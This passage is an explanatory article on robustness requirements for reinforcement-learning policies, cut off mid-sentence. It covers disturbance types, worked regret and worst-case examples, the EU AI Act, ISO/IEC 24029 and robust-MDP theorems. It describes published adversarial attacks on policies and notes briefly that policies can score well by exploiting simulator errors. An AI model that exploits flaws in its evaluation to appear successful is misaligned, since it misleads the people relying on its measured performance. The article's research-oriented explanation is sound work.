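# Robustness requirements for reinforcement learning policies: their cost, explanation and formal verification

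## Reinforcement learning policies and the disturbances they meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what the program observes. A policy that scores well in training can fail once a sensor drifts, an attacker tampers with its input, or the robot it controls turns out heavier than the simulated one. Engineers can guard against this with a robustness requirement, which states a range of disturbances under which the policy must keep performing. But a policy that meets such a requirement often collects less reward when there are no disturbances. It takes some care to define this loss and to decide what evidence could show that the requirement helped.

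### States, actions and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

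In a simple example, a heater acts once an hour in a room that is either cold or warm. If the heater runs, the room is warm the next hour, and if it stays off, the room is cold. Heating a room that is already warm wastes gas. The designer gives a reward of 1 for every hour in which the heater runs in a cold room or stays off in a warm one, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy π gives the probability π(x, u) of taking each action u in state x. Its value function V(x) is the expected discounted sum of rewards starting from x. The best policy here receives a reward of 1 every hour, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The Q-function Q(x, u) is the expected discounted sum if the heater takes action u now and follows the policy afterwards. Leaving the heater off in a cold room gives a reward of 0 now and 0.9 × 10 later, so Q is 9. The advantage A(x, u) = Q(x, u) − V(x)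 is then −1, meaning that this one mistake lowers the expected discounted sum by 1.

The nominal return J(π) of a policy π is its value averaged over the starting states when there are no disturbances. J* is the highest nominal return any policy can reach (10 for the heater), and the nominal loss of π is J* − J(π).

Policy-gradient training looks for a good policy by adjusting the network's weights θ directly. The program runs the current policy, usually in a simulator, and records states, actions and rewards. It estimates the advantage of each action taken, then shifts the weights so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. In symbols, it follows an estimate of the gradient

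∇J(θ) ∝ E[ A(x, u) ∇ log π_θ(x, u) ]

and repeats. A3C, TRPO and PPO are widely used algorithms of this family. DQN, an older alternative, trains a network to approximate the Q-function and picks whichever action has the highest Q. Nothing in either recipe rewards a policy for behaving well on inputs that training never produced.

### Where disturbance enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, classifies disturbances by where they occur in the loop between policy and environment.

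The observation may be wrong, as when the room is cold but the thermometer shows warm. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) describes such errors with a noise kernel, a table T(y | x) that gives the probability of observing y when the true state is x. If the thermometer errs one time in ten in either state, the heater's average reward is 0.9 an hour and its disturbed return is 9.

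A disturbance may corrupt an action after the policy chooses it but before it is executed. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two models of this, one in which a corrupted action replaces the chosen one with a fixed probability and one in which the environment receives a blend of the two.

The dynamics may also differ from those in training. Mass, friction or wind may change, or a robot's torso may measure 0.5 instead of the 0.3 used in training (an example from Gu and colleagues). *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which a second policy observes the state and injects harmful forces or parameter shifts.

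Moving a policy from simulator to deployment can bring all of these disturbances at once. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, and trace it to observations, actions, transitions and rewards. They apply these four categories to language-model agents that call software tools, and cite tests in which switching the instructions from English to Chinese raised one model's error rate from 5.5% to 46.5%. The switch disturbed the model's observations without sensor noise or an attacker. The model interpreted the request correctly but copied Chinese values into an interface that requires English ones.

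Training can widen the gap between simulation and reality beyond what the simulator's errors alone would suggest. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting those errors. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that feedback amplifies any gap and that the measure of success may also be faulty. For example, a simulator may credit a robot for inserting a part to the right depth when the part would not hold in a real fixture. Making the policy more tolerant of sensor noise would not correct this error in the reward.

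Policies built for robustness do not yet handle this range of disturbances. Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often fell short on hard tasks even when the disturbance occurred at a single point, and they attributed this partly to methods being designed for only one type of disturbance.

### Random noise, adversaries and the attacks of 2017

Unlike random noise, an adversary chooses whichever permitted disturbance hurts the particular policy most. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines this formally for observations. Each true state s has a permitted set B(s), and the adversary shows the policy the member of B(s) that leads to the lowest expected return, called the worst-case return. An adversary that can swap every thermometer reading lowers the heater's return from 10 to 0, whereas random errors in one reading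 out of ten lowered it only to 9. The worst-case return matters even when nobody is attacking the policy, because the adversary can also represent the worst measurement error that a sensor's specification allows.

Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny, well-chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. In early 2017 several groups showed that policies have the same weakness. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) dealt with interference during training. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained policies for four Atari video games. They used the fast gradient sign method, which brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount, choosing the direction that does more to turn the policy away from its preferred action. On a brightness scale from 0 to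 1, changing pixels by 0.001 in many cases cut the score by half or more.

A change that small disappears when the picture is stored in 8-bit form, so an attacker would need access to the numbers that reach the network, not just to the screen. But the attacker did not need access to the network itself, since perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on a separately trained policy still lowered scores in most games, though by less.

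An attacker can also exploit the fact that a policy acts over time, which a classifier of single images does not. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another, for instance when the ball in Pong was about to reach the paddle. This did as much damage as attacking every frame, but altered only a quarter as many frames. Their second tactic used a planned sequence of false observations to steer the policy to a state the attacker had chosen, and it worked more than 70% of the time.

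Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with adversarial changes on Pong. Uniform random noise of size 0.02 had little effect and noise of 0.05 ruined play, while adversarial changes succeeded at sizes about ten times smaller. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), however, reports that small random noise alone noticeably hurt its policies, so its later experiments attack only policies already hardened with random noise in training. Without such a control, an experimenter can credit an attack with damage that random noise alone would have done.

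Resistance to ordinary noise is poor evidence of resistance to an adversary. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied controllers for four-legged robots that cope with sensor noise and shoves in practice, and found small, well-designed sequences of disturbances that made them fail badly. Highly skilled policies can also be vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested Go programs far stronger than any human after adding defences against a known adversary. When that adversary was retrained with 8% of the computing power spent on one defence, it beat the defended program again.

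Not all of this fragility comes from neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a small grid world with no network, where the optimal policy is still fragile under false observations. The heater's best policy, a table with two entries, is also fragile. It depends entirely on the thermometer because the right action differs between the two states.

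A constant policy has the same action probabilities in every state. For example, a heater that ignores its thermometer and chooses its action by coin toss every hour earns a return of 5 whether its sensor is perfect or broken. One natural measure of robustness is robustness regret, the nominal return minus the return under a given disturbance. The regret here is zero, so the policy is perfectly robust by this measure even though it controls the heat badly.

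### What a robustness requirement has to specify

"The heating should cope with an unreliable thermometer" is not yet something anyone can check. A usable requirement has to fix which disturbances it allows and which quantity it protects. It also needs a threshold, and it must say whether the threshold has to hold always, on average or with high probability. Here is a precise version:

> For every noise kernel that shows the wrong state with probability at most 0.1, whether the room is cold or warm, the expected discounted return from a cold start (γ = 0.9) is at least 8.5.

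The policy that trusts the thermometer passes, because its return never falls below 9 under any such kernel. The coin-tossing policy fails with 5.

The requirement mixes two of the modes. It must hold for every kernel in the set, but within each kernel it limits only an average over random errors. A stricter owner might want the heater to make no mistakes for a whole day. With one error in ten, the chance of 24 correct hours in a row is 0.9^24, or about 8%. The same policy with the same thermometer therefore comfortably meets the vague sentence if it refers to the average, but almost always fails if it means a full day without mistakes.

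A designer who worries about losing performance when there is no disturbance will add a clause that the nominal loss J* − J(π) may not exceed a tolerance ε. With ε = 1, this clause alone rules out the coin.

### Testing and formal verification

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check whether the heater meets its requirement. For a network with thousands of inputs, the obvious approach is to try many disturbances. An attack is a more targeted version of this, which searches for a disturbance that lowers return. If the search succeeds, the policy has a weakness, but if it fails, a better search might still find one. More generally, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his note *EWD268* that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that none are left, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample.

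Formal verification tries to prove the property for all the allowed inputs together. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the task for a network f as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a laser distance sensor, and can go forward, left or right. X contains every reading within a small margin of "obstacle straight ahead". Y contains the outputs in which left or right scores higher than forward. A proof of the implication is a certificate that no error within the margin makes the robot choose to drive on. (Other certificates hold only with a stated probability.)

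A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed by computing a set somewhat larger than the network's true set of outputs. If this larger set fits inside Y, the property holds. If part of it lies outside Y, the network may actually produce outputs there, or that part may come only from the approximation.

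The lidar property is step-wise, meaning that it concerns a single decision. A closed-loop property concerns the whole trajectory that the policy and environment produce together, for instance that the robot never collides with anything, whatever permitted position it starts from. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can pass a local robustness check at every time step and still end up in an unsafe state, because small errors compound. Proving a closed-loop property also requires a model of the environment, and the proof applies to the real robot only as far as that model is accurate.

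### Robustness, but not at any cost

Most work on disturbed observations tries to make policies more robust and treats the lost reward as a side effect. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues object to this priority in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*. Their 2022 preprint opens by remarking that robustness may not be desirable "at any price", and asks that the changes it makes to an otherwise optimal policy be explainable and quantifiable. The published version of 2024 says "at any cost" and also asks that the changes be formally verifiable.

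Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a common situation in which the designer can train in a clean simulator and knows that deployment will bring sensor faults or communication delays, but does not know their structure. Training against one guessed disturbance may then produce unexpected behaviour under the real one. The usual remedies, adding penalty terms to the training objective or training against an adversary, also lose the convergence guarantees known for policy-gradient algorithms. They instead fix the tolerance ε first, then look for the most robust policy among those whose nominal loss stays within ε. They prove that, under stated assumptions, their training scheme converges to such a policy, at least locally.

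The paper interprets two of the three demands more narrowly than their names suggest. "Explainability" means a bound on how far the policy falls below the optimum, and "verifiability" means that the training algorithm keeps its convergence guarantees. The heater's owner can use a bound of ε to see how much return the change may have lost, but not to find the hours in which the heater now behaves differently. A theorem that training converges in the limit does not verify the particular network obtained when training stopped.

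## Measures of what robustness costs and gains

The coin-tossing heater had zero robustness regret but still heated the room badly, so regret alone is not enough to judge whether a robustness requirement was worthwhile. Researchers and standards bodies use several other measures, which can rank the same policies in different orders. The differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

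### Two states and an unreliable sensor

At each step, an agent is in state A or B with equal probability, regardless of its earlier actions, and chooses action L or R. In A, L gives a reward of 1 and R gives −9. In B, R gives 1 and L gives 0. The sensor shows the wrong state with probability p, independently at each step. All returns in this example are averages per step. Every step is alike, so the discounted sum with γ = 0.9 is ten times as large.

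The optimal policy plays L in A and R in B, and earns 1 per step when the sensor is accurate. Sensor errors make it play R in A with probability p, so its average reward there is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p. In B its average reward is 1 − p. Its disturbed return is therefore 1 − 5.5p, which is −0.1 at p = 0.2.

A policy that always plays L earns 1 in A and 0 in B, or 0.5 on average, whatever the sensor shows. The optimal policy earns 1 − 5.5p on average when the sensor's error rate is p, so the two policies break even at p = 1/11, or about 9%. At lower error rates the optimal policy still earns more, even though it is the only one whose reward the errors reduce.

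The same calculation applies to a sensor that fails only some of the time. Suppose it is perfect on most days but misreads one state in five on bad days. Always playing L is then the better policy only if the average error rate exceeds 1/11, which requires more than 5 days in 11 to be bad.

These are the results for five policies at p = 0.2:

| Policy | Nominal return | Nominal loss | Disturbed return | Robustness regret |
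| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L in A, R in B (optimal) | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| L in A, coin toss in B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Always L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always R | −4 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| R in A, L in B (reversed) | −4.5 | 5.5 | −3.4 | −1.1 |

### Nominal loss and robustness regret

Nominal loss, J* − J(π), is the return lost by using policy π instead of an optimal policy when there is no noise. Calculating it requires no assumptions about the noise, but it does require J*, which is unknown for most realistic tasks. Experimenters usually substitute the return of an ordinarily trained policy, which understates the loss if that policy is suboptimal.

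Robustness regret requires a noise kernel T. Jarne Ornia and colleagues first define a disturbed policy, which averages the original policy over the states that the sensor might show:

⟨π,T⟩(x, u) = Σ_y T(y | x) π(y, u)

At p = 0.2, for example, the disturbed version of the optimal policy plays L with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The regret is then

ρ(π, T) = J(π) − J(⟨π,T⟩).

This definition treats a policy with a faulty sensor as a different policy with a perfect sensor. That works because the policy has no memory and the sensor draws a new error at every step. The definition does not cover a sensor that freezes at its last reading, because its output then depends on an earlier state.

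Ranking the five policies in the table by regret alone would put the worst one, the reversed policy, first. It picks the wrong action in both states, so misreading the state makes it pick the right one. Noise therefore raises its return from −4.5 to −3.4, which makes its regret negative. Always playing R has zero regret, the same as always playing L, even though it loses 4 per step.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can never have negative regret. The disturbed policy is also a policy, so its return cannot exceed J*. Negative regret is therefore a useful warning that a policy is suboptimal. For example, a policy with a regret of −1.1 must have a nominal loss of at least 1.1.

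Adding the two measures removes both traps:

J* − J(⟨π,T⟩) = nominal loss + robustness regret

The sum is 0.5 for always playing L, 0.8 for the policy that tosses a coin in B, 1.1 for the optimal policy, 4.4 for the reversed policy and 5 for always playing R. The sum ranks policies by their reward under the noise. But a designer can calculate it only for a known or assumed kernel, and it combines a loss that is certain with one that occurs only if the noise appears.

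### κ-robustness within a tolerance

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy κ-robust against a kernel T if its regret is at most κ, and "maximally robust" if its regret is at most zero. The definition concerns one kernel at a time, so a policy can be 0.1-robust against one kind of sensor fault and far less robust against another. κ is in units of reward, so if the designer doubles every reward, κ doubles even though the policy behaves the same.

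In these terms, their design problem is to minimise κ within the tolerance ε. In the two-state example this takes a few lines. Let a be the probability of playing R in A, and b the probability of playing L in B, so that both are probabilities of a mistake. Then

nominal loss = 5a + 0.5b

regret = 5.5p(1 − a − b)

A mistake in A or B lowers the regret equally, but a mistake in A uses ten times as much of the tolerance, so the designer should use the whole tolerance in B. For a per-step tolerance ε up to 0.5, the best policy plays L in B with probability 2ε, and its regret is 5.5p(1 − 2ε). At a tolerance of 0.25, this is the policy that tosses a coin in B.

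Lower regret does not always mean a higher disturbed return. The disturbed return of this best policy is

1 − 5.5p + (11p − 1)ε.

At p = 0.2, each unit of tolerance raises the disturbed return by 1.2 units, which is a worthwhile trade. At p = 0.05, the last term is negative. A tolerance of 0.25 then halves the regret, from 0.275 to 0.1375, but the policy's return is lower than the optimal policy's with both an accurate sensor (0.75 against 1) and a faulty one (0.61 against 0.73). The policy is more robust by the definition, but the owner would not prefer it at this error rate or any lower one.

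A designer who does not know the noise can therefore limit the loss from robustness to ε, but cannot tell whether the deployed system's error rate will be above or below its break-even rate.

A large tolerance causes a different problem if the designer lets regret fall below zero. With ε = 1, the policy with the lowest regret always plays L in B and plays R in A one time in ten. At p = 0.2 its regret is −0.11, because it earns 0 with an accurate sensor and 0.11 with the faulty one. Always playing L would earn 0.5 in both cases. The search should stop at zero regret and leave any remaining tolerance unused.

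### Relative degradation

Regret is measured in units of reward, so it is hard to compare across tasks. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) use a ratio instead in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They subtract the nominal return from the disturbed return and divide by the nominal return, so −0.3 means that the disturbance removed 30% of the return.

Their results on simulated robots show that a policy with a better ratio can still be the worse choice. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return of an ordinarily trained policy fell from 5381 to −3107 under the most damaging attack, a ratio of about −1.58. The return of a policy trained against an adversary fell only from 1709 to 1648, a ratio of about −0.03. But the second policy's nominal return was 68% lower than the first's. Under random noise, the ordinary policy's return was still 5329, compared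 with 2026 for the adversarially trained one. The ordinary policy is therefore the better choice when sensors are expected to be noisy but no attacks are expected, despite its far worse ratio.

The empirical results also include a likely case of the negative-regret trap. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversarially trained policy earned an average return of 2101 undisturbed and 3156 under one of the attacks. The policy was suboptimal, so changing its actions could raise its return. Returns also varied by more than 500 around each average, so chance may explain part of the rise. Li and colleagues define their ratio as never positive, which holds for the strongest possible adversary, because it can always leave an observation unchanged, but not for every actual attack.

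Dividing by the nominal return can also mislead. If the designer of the two-state example adds 10 to every payment, the decisions and the regret stay the same, but at p = 0.2 the optimal policy's ratio goes from −1.1 to −0.1, which makes a severe loss look minor. When the nominal return is negative, the ratio has the wrong sign. Noise improves the reversed policy's return from −4.5 to −3.4, but the ratio is −0.24, as if the policy had lost a quarter of its return.

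### Worst-case return

A policy's worst-case return is its lowest return over all allowed disturbances. The allowed set normally includes the case of no disturbance, so noise cannot raise a policy's worst-case return above its noise-free return. Suppose the set contains every kernel with an error probability of at most 0.2 in each state. The reversed policy then has a worst-case return of −4.5, which occurs when the sensor makes no errors. The worst-case return is −0.1 for the optimal policy and 0.5 for always playing L.

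Always playing L therefore has the better worst-case return. If the real error rate is 2%, however, it earns 0.39 less per step than the optimal policy, which earns 0.89. If the designer allows error rates only up to 5%, the optimal policy has a worst-case return of about 0.73 and beats always playing L. The choice between policies thus depends largely on the allowed set of error rates, and the measure does not help the designer choose that set.

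Experimenters estimate a policy's worst-case return by attacking it. Li and colleagues test six disturbances, one of which is random noise, and report the lowest average return. Apart from sampling error, this figure can overstate the true worst-case return but not understate it, because an untested attack might lower the return further.

### Distances between actions and between observations

Some measures use only the actions a policy would take, not its returns. Comparing two sets of action probabilities takes much less computation because it doesn't require running the environment.

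The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a finite set of actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each action. In a given state, the distance between two policies is 0 if they are identical there and 1 if they never choose the same action.

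At p = 0.2, the optimal policy and its disturbed version are 0.2 apart in both A and B, but the resulting loss per visit is 2 in A and 0.2 in B. Always playing L and always playing R each agree with the optimal policy in one state and differ completely in the other, so both are at an average distance of 0.5 from it. Their nominal losses, however, are 0.5 and 5, respectively.

A small distance still limits how much the expected reward can change in a single step. The change is at most the distance multiplied by the gap in reward between the best and worst actions, which is 10 in A and 1 in B. When actions influence later states, the gap must be between Q-values, which a designer can usually only estimate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use total variation to bound how far a trained policy is from the policies that a given kernel leaves unchanged. On its own, this bounds the difference in behaviour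 but not the lost return.

For a sensor that gives numbers, a natural measure is the radius around the accurate reading within which the action does not change. Suppose the sensor in the example reads −1 in A and +1 in B when accurate, and the optimal policy plays L for readings below 0 and R for readings above 0. Any error smaller than 1 does not change the action, so the radius is 1 in both states. If the errors stay below 1, the regret is zero, and the policy achieves this without giving up any reward.

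The designer can also move the switching point to 0.8. The radius then grows to 1.8 in A, where mistakes are serious, and shrinks to 0.2 in B, where they are minor. The nominal return and the average radius both stay at 1. An evaluator who reported only the average radius would therefore miss this improvement, and would also miss the danger of a switching point at −0.8.

A large radius does not make an action correct, since a policy that always plays R has an infinite radius even where R is the wrong action. The radius also does not measure how much the policy loses once an error exceeds it. With continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, almost any change in the input shifts the output slightly, so an engineer has to allow some small change in the action. Later sections explain how solvers compute a certified radius and how model checkers find the largest sensor deviation under which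 a whole trajectory stays safe.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 legally requires robustness in systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise in their environment. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake.

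Article 15 does not specify which disturbances a system must withstand, how much performance it may lose or how to measure robustness. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a robustness level. A provider could therefore publish a figure for accuracy without disturbances and give the buyer no regret or worst-case figure to compare it with.

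Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this complaint in detail in *Lost in Vagueness*. They argue that a robustness claim is meaningful only if it specifies what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on how the system is used. A self-driving car needs protection against adversarial inputs, whereas an epidemiologist's model for forecasting the spread of a virus may not. They do not want one threshold for everyone, and the two-state example supports them. Which policy is better changes at an error rate of 1/11 in that example, and this threshold would be different if the wrong action in A cost 2 instead of 9.

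The duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and law enforcement. The start is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment attributes part of the difficulty to technical standards being prepared late.

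Many reinforcement learning policies control machines, which the amendment treats separately. It moves machinery to a different part of Annex I and requires the Commission to add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law. These requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028. The provider of a robot arm may therefore meet the robustness duty through machinery rules that the Commission has not yet written.

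The standard that should fill in the details is at an early stage. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, names the draft prEN 18229-2 as the coming European standard on accuracy and robustness, but the draft's entry in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now describes it as a standard on transparency. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, work on a separate part about robustness began on 4 August 2026, just under sixteen months before the first deadline.

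### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview. It defines a robust system as one that keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances". Taken literally, a policy that always plays R fully satisfies this definition under any misreading, because its performance is always −4. The overview's treatment of measurement is more careful. It notes that statistical, formal and empirical methods each give only partial indicators, which an evaluator has to combine.

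Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods. It defines an output as stable if it stays the same while the inputs vary over a given domain. An evaluator can ask whether the variation stays under a threshold, or ask for the largest domain over which the output is stable, which generalizes the action radius. The stability clauses require a claim to include the input domain, the output values and the expected property, but they don't set a minimum size for the stable domain. Two networks can be compared fairly only if they perform the same task on the same domain and prove the same objective, so a radius for one robot's camera can't be used as a benchmark for another robot's lidar.

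Part 2 also distinguishes local properties, which concern variations around one sample input, from global ones, which hold over all valid inputs. Local properties are easier to write down, but for a policy the samples must cover the states it will reach, and a disturbance may lead it to states that the samples left out.

A draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), deals with statistical methods and comes closest to κ-robustness. The evaluator measures performance under expected and unexpected conditions, and the system counts as robust if the drop is smaller than a threshold chosen beforehand. The draft requires the organisation to set this threshold itself, based on the task, the domain and existing good practice, and to justify it in writing.

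Such a test can mislead in the same ways as regret. A policy that always plays R passes at any positive threshold, and so does the reversed policy, because its performance rises under noise. The draft does treat performance as a separate property on which robustness builds, and Article 15 requires accuracy alongside robustness. An assessor who first sets a minimum performance without disturbance, and then measures the drop, would reject both policies.

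The draft also allows a threshold on the probability that a system violates some property. As with the heater's full day without mistakes, such a threshold can reverse a judgement based on averages. At an error rate of 2%, the optimal policy gets an average reward of 0.89 per step, compared with 0.5 for always playing L. But if the property is that the agent never receives the reward of −9 during 24 steps, the optimal policy violates it about 21% of the time, while a policy of always playing L never violates it.

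For an agent that acts over time, the draft describes a reachability test, which checks whether the agent can enter a given set of states. The test requires sampling whole sequences of decisions instead of independent inputs. According to the draft, sampling can miss the sequences that lead to those states, and the probability of the missed sequences is hard to estimate.

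## Theorems on whether robustness must cost return

In the two-state example, the policy with the best worst-case return earned half a point less per step than the optimal policy when the sensor was accurate. This proves that robustness can reduce return, but not that it must. Two groups of theorems address the general question, and their conclusions differ because they allow different disturbances. One group shows that nominal and worst-case return can conflict, and that a policy with the best worst-case return from every state may not exist. The other proves that the ordinary optimal policy is already the most robust one.

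### Uncertain dynamics

The older theorems concern uncertainty about the dynamics, not the sensor. In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, called the uncertainty set. The policy observes the true state and picks an action. An opponent, called nature, then picks the transition probabilities from the set that lead to the lowest return. A maximin policy achieves the highest return against this opponent.

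Suppose a delivery robot can cross a wet floor, for a reward of 10 if it stays upright and 0 if it slips, or take a detour for a certain reward of 8. The designer estimates the chance of slipping at 5%, so crossing earns 9.5 on average. But if the uncertainty set contains every probability up to 30%, crossing earns an average of only 7 in the worst case. The maximin policy therefore takes the detour, and loses 1.5 on average if the estimate is right. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) calls this nominal loss the "price of robustness", a term it credits to Bertsimas and Sim. If the set stops at 15%, crossing earns an average of at least 8.5, so the maximin policy crosses and the price of robustness is zero.

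Over many steps, the worst-case value of a state x satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

V(x) = max_u { r(x, u) + γ min_{P ∈ U(x, u)} Σ_x′ P(x′) V(x′) }

Here r(x, u) is the reward for action u in state x, and U(x, u) is the set of allowed probability distributions over the next state. Without the minimum, this is the equation for an ordinary MDP. A program can solve it by starting from a guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

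The equation is valid only if nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Suilen, Badings and colleagues call an uncertainty set with this property (s, a)-rectangular in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Many physical uncertainties are not rectangular. For example, a robot with an unknown payload might tip over on slopes if the payload is heavy and skid in corners if it is light. A rectangular set allows the payload to be heavy on every slope and light in every corner, which is impossible for a real payload. The maximin policy then guards against this impossible case and may give up nominal return without any benefit.

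Dropping rectangularity makes the problem much harder. For convex rectangular sets, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time, and some deterministic policy without memory is optimal. Without any rectangularity, evaluation is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to be randomized and depend on the history.

Randomness can help even in a single decision. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, action a pays 50 with probability q and 100 otherwise, while action b pays 100 with probability q and 50 otherwise. An adversary can choose any q from 0.1 to 0.9. If it sees the action first, it can hold the expected payoff to 55. If it must choose q beforehand, a policy that tosses a fair coin has an expected payoff of 75 whatever q is, whereas a policy that always picks the same action guarantees only 55. However, if q is 0.1, the coin-tossing policy's expected payoff is 20 less than the 95 from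 always choosing a.

Grand-Clément (2026) adds a practical objection to randomised policies in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They leave part of the decision to a random number generator, which would be hard to explain to doctors choosing a treatment. A designer who wants both robustness and explainability may therefore have to reject the policy with the best guarantee.

### Computing the trade-off between nominal and worst-case return

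Maximin policies treat the designer's best estimate as just one more member of the uncertainty set. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, object that this can produce mediocre performance under all parameters, and that the result depends heavily on a set that designers often choose ad hoc. They keep both the nominal return J(π) and the worst-case return, written W(π), in view instead. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy with the same W has a higher J. Xu and Mannor prove that every such policy maximises the weighted sum

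λ J(π) + (1 − λ) W(π)

for some weight λ between 0 and 1. Conversely, any policy that maximises the sum for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto efficient.

When only the rewards are uncertain, and independently in each state, an algorithm can compute the whole frontier of efficient policies. For discounted returns, it represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. These frequencies obey linear constraints, and the nominal return is a linear function of them. The worst-case return involves a minimum over possible rewards, but linear-programming duality turns that into a maximum, so the problem for any fixed λ is a linear program. The algorithm solves it for λ = 0 and then follows the solution from one corner of the feasible region to the next as λ grows. Finitely many corners cover all values of λ. The number of steps can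 be exponential in theory, but the method reportedly works well in practice.

This is close to ideal for a designer with a tolerance ε, who can read off the best worst-case return available at a nominal loss of ε and see whether a slightly larger tolerance would raise it much. Xu and Mannor's example is a machine that costs more to run as it ages and that the owner can replace at a fixed price. The policy that ignores uncertainty has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The maximin policy raises the expected cost by about 12%, to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%, to 25.68. Other policies offer a range of compromises between these two.

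The method fails when transition probabilities are uncertain. In Xu and Mannor's counterexample, a process moves to state "left" or state "right" with equal probability. From "left" it nominally reaches a payoff of 10, but in the worst case it goes to state D. From "right" it always goes to D. In D the policy can take a guaranteed payoff of 5 or a gamble that pays 8 nominally and 4 at worst. With equal weight on nominal and worst-case return, the gamble is better after "right", because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. After "left", D never occurs under the nominal model, so the choice there affects only the worst case, and the guaranteed 5 is better. The best action in D therefore depends on how the process got there, so a policy that considers only the current state cannot achieve the best trade-off. The problem is intractable in general.

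A designer can still vary the size of the uncertainty set and solve a maximin problem for each size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that this traces a nearly Pareto-optimal frontier for a related class of problems, in which a probability distribution is uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so that implausible parameters can count less than plausible ones.

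These results allow the frontier to be a single point. For the robot whose chance of slipping is at most 15%, crossing the floor maximizes both nominal and worst-case return. Whether robustness reduces nominal return depends on the size and shape of the uncertainty set.

### Disturbed observations

When a sensor is faulty, the dynamics are as expected, but the policy acts on the wrong state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, by Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues, models this as a state-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary from the first section replaces the true state x with a member of the permitted set B(x). The adversary's choice depends only on x and does not change over time.

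For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is easy in principle. The adversary faces an ordinary MDP of its own, in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Ordinary MDPs always have a deterministic solution that is best from every state, so an optimal adversary always exists. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

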